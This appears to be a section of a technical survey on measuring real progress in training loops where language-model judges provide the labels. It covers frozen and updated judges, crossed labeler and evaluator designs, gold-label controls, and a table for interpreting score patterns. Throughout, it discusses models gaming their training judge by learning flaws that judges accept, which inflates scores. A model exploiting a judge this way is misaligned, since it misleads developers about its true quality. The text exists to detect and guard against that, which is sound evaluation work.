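Suppose the first judge scores the first answers at 60 and the latest answers at 68, and the updated judge scores the latest answers at 75. The reported gain is 15 points, of which 8 come from the change in the answers and 7 from the change in the judge.

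The 8 points may come from the model learning to exploit the frozen judge, and the 7 points may reflect real quality that the updated judge learned to recognize and the first one missed. A second version of the toy model shows why the two scores can't distinguish real gains from false ones. Suppose the model starts at 4 and the judge's ideal at 8. In each round the model moves halfway toward the judge's ideal, and the ideal moves a quarter of the way toward the model. They converge at about 6.7. The first and updated judges give the same scores whether the true ideal is 10, which would mean the judge has become less accurate, or 6, which would mean it has become more accurate.

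The developer has to test both judges on items with gold labels to find out which has happened. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a loop whose judge was retrained along with the model and tested after every round on a standard benchmark for judges. The judge's accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, so updating a judge doesn't always make it worse. But a fixed benchmark contains none of the trained model's new answers, so the gold items should include some of its answers from the latest round.

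In *VeriFine* (2026), a loop for reasoning about physical tasks, a fixed evaluator with access to reference answers measured a relative gain of 18.2% over three rounds. The loop's final judge, which had no reference answers, measured 22.2%. The difference could reflect inflation by the updated judge, but it could also reflect a lower starting score, since relative gains depend on where the scores start. The fixed evaluator's scores rose by 11 points from 60.6. The same 11 points would be a gain of 22.2% for a judge that scored the original model at about 50. Comparing the gains in points, on a common scale, would avoid this ambiguity.

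Keeping the first judge for evaluation doesn't mean it should also supply the training labels. *What Is Missing* (2026) suggests that a fixed judge may make training more stable because its feedback doesn't shift as the model changes. The fixed votes in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment support this, but *RecurSE*'s results don't. With a frozen copy of the original model as the grader, accuracy on the human-verified criteria peaked at 62.7%, compared with 73.7% at the chosen checkpoint when the grader was updated at every step. On HealthBench, the loop with the frozen grader fell from 85.0% to 76.0% by the end of training.

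### Crossing two labelers with two evaluators

If a loop's score rises more under a related judge than under an independent one, the related judge may be biased, or it may simply give more credit for any kind of training. A crossed design can separate these explanations. The developer starts two loops from the same model, with labels from family A in one and from family B in the other. Frozen judges from both families then score the first and latest answers of both loops. Suppose these are the measured gains in points:

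| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Loop labeled by A | 15 | 9 |
| Loop labeled by B | 10 | 12 |

The *interaction* is the extra gain that evaluator A gives loop A over loop B, minus the extra gain that evaluator B gives it:

(15 − 10) − (9 − 12) = 8

This figure measures the extra gain each evaluator gives to the loop its own family labeled, here an average of 4 points. Two other differences cancel out. If loop A really improved more, both evaluators should give it a larger gain. If evaluator A scores all trained models higher, it should raise the gains of both loops. Li and colleagues' preference leakage experiments had a similar layout but compared fully trained student models, so they could not show whether the bias grew with further rounds.

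The interaction can't detect errors that the two families share. In the example, each loop gains 9 or 10 points under the evaluator from the other family. If the gold score rises by 9 in both loops, nearly all of that gain is real. If it rises by 3, most of the gain comes from flaws that both evaluators accept. The interaction is 8 in both cases. An interaction of zero would therefore rule out an average bias by evaluators toward their own family, but not shared drift. Adding evaluators helps only to the extent that their errors differ, which the effective number of judges measures.

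The developer should use the same prompts, training method and number of steps in both loops, and repeat each loop with different random seeds. Otherwise an unusual training run could look like an effect of the labeler. The interaction combines four gains, so it is noisier than any one of them.

### Training a control on gold labels

Even when the judge is not at fault, the gold score can stay flat because the model is too small, the problems are too hard or the training is too short. A control loop that trains on gold labels but is otherwise identical shows how much improvement was possible, as Zhou's answer-key control did on a small scale. The control's training labels must come from outside the gold set used for scoring.

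*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) has a particularly useful set of controls. The researchers trained copies of one model for 100 steps, changed only the reward, and checked the results against the correct answers to 500 math problems:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Judge that accounts for its own uncertainty | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

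The random reward shows how much accuracy changes when the labels contain no information. Above that baseline, the answer key added 4.1 points and the better judge added 4.0, so the better judge captured nearly all of the available gain, while the ordinary judge captured about two-thirds. The difference between the better judge and the answer key has a 95% interval from −1.75 to 1.50 points, so the true share could be noticeably lower. The runs were also short. Shafayat and colleagues' model performed about as well as its control for hundreds of steps before it collapsed, so a comparison at step 100 would have missed the collapse.

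Sometimes the gold-trained control hardly improves either. *Phantom Gains* (2026) trained a model on its own answers, selected either by majority vote or by the answer key. Each run newly solved at most two of the problems the model had rarely solved before, compared with 8 to 11 after training on a stronger model's answers. When a model almost never produces a correct answer, even perfect labels leave few correct answers to train on, so replacing the judge would not help. The paper also compared repeated evaluations of the untrained model with one another, which shows how large a "gain" can appear by chance.

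A control trained on the answer key can fail. In Yue and Vance's experiments, four of six such runs collapsed for one combination of model and dataset, while none of the 18 runs trained on the model's own votes did. Comparing against a single control run could therefore make a self-labeling loop look better than it is.

### Reading the scores together

The gold set also has to cover more than the skill that the loop is training. The smallest Qwen model in *RecurSE* kept improving on the hard criteria its developers monitored while it got worse elsewhere:

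| Test | Before training | Chosen checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria for the same kind of task | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have trained to the end. Liu and colleagues chose the earlier checkpoint by also measuring how closely the grader's scores matched human-verified ones. They gave this measure twice as much weight as the judge's accuracy. The grader's reliability peaked near step 130 and then declined, which accuracy on hard criteria did not reveal.

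The table below lists the main patterns a developer may see. The training judge is the frozen first version, and all three scores come from the same held-out answers. "Flat" means the uncertainty, which depends on the number of gold labels, is small enough to rule out a worthwhile gain.

| Training judge | Independent judge | Gold score | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Self-correction. If the judges' scores rise faster than the gold score, part of the measured gain is still inflated. |
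| Rises | Rises | Flat | Shared drift. The model is learning to produce flaws that both judges accept. |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Shared drift that is making the model worse. An earlier checkpoint is probably better. |
| Rises | Flat | Flat | Inflation specific to the training judge, from self-preference or another weakness. |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | Exploitation of the training judge. The independent judge can help decide when to stop. |
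| Rises | Flat or falls | Rises | A real gain that the independent judge misses, perhaps because the model has overtaken it. |
| Flat | Flat | Rises | A real gain that neither judge can detect, or scores already near the top of the scale. |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | No learning. The gold-trained control shows whether better labels would have helped. |
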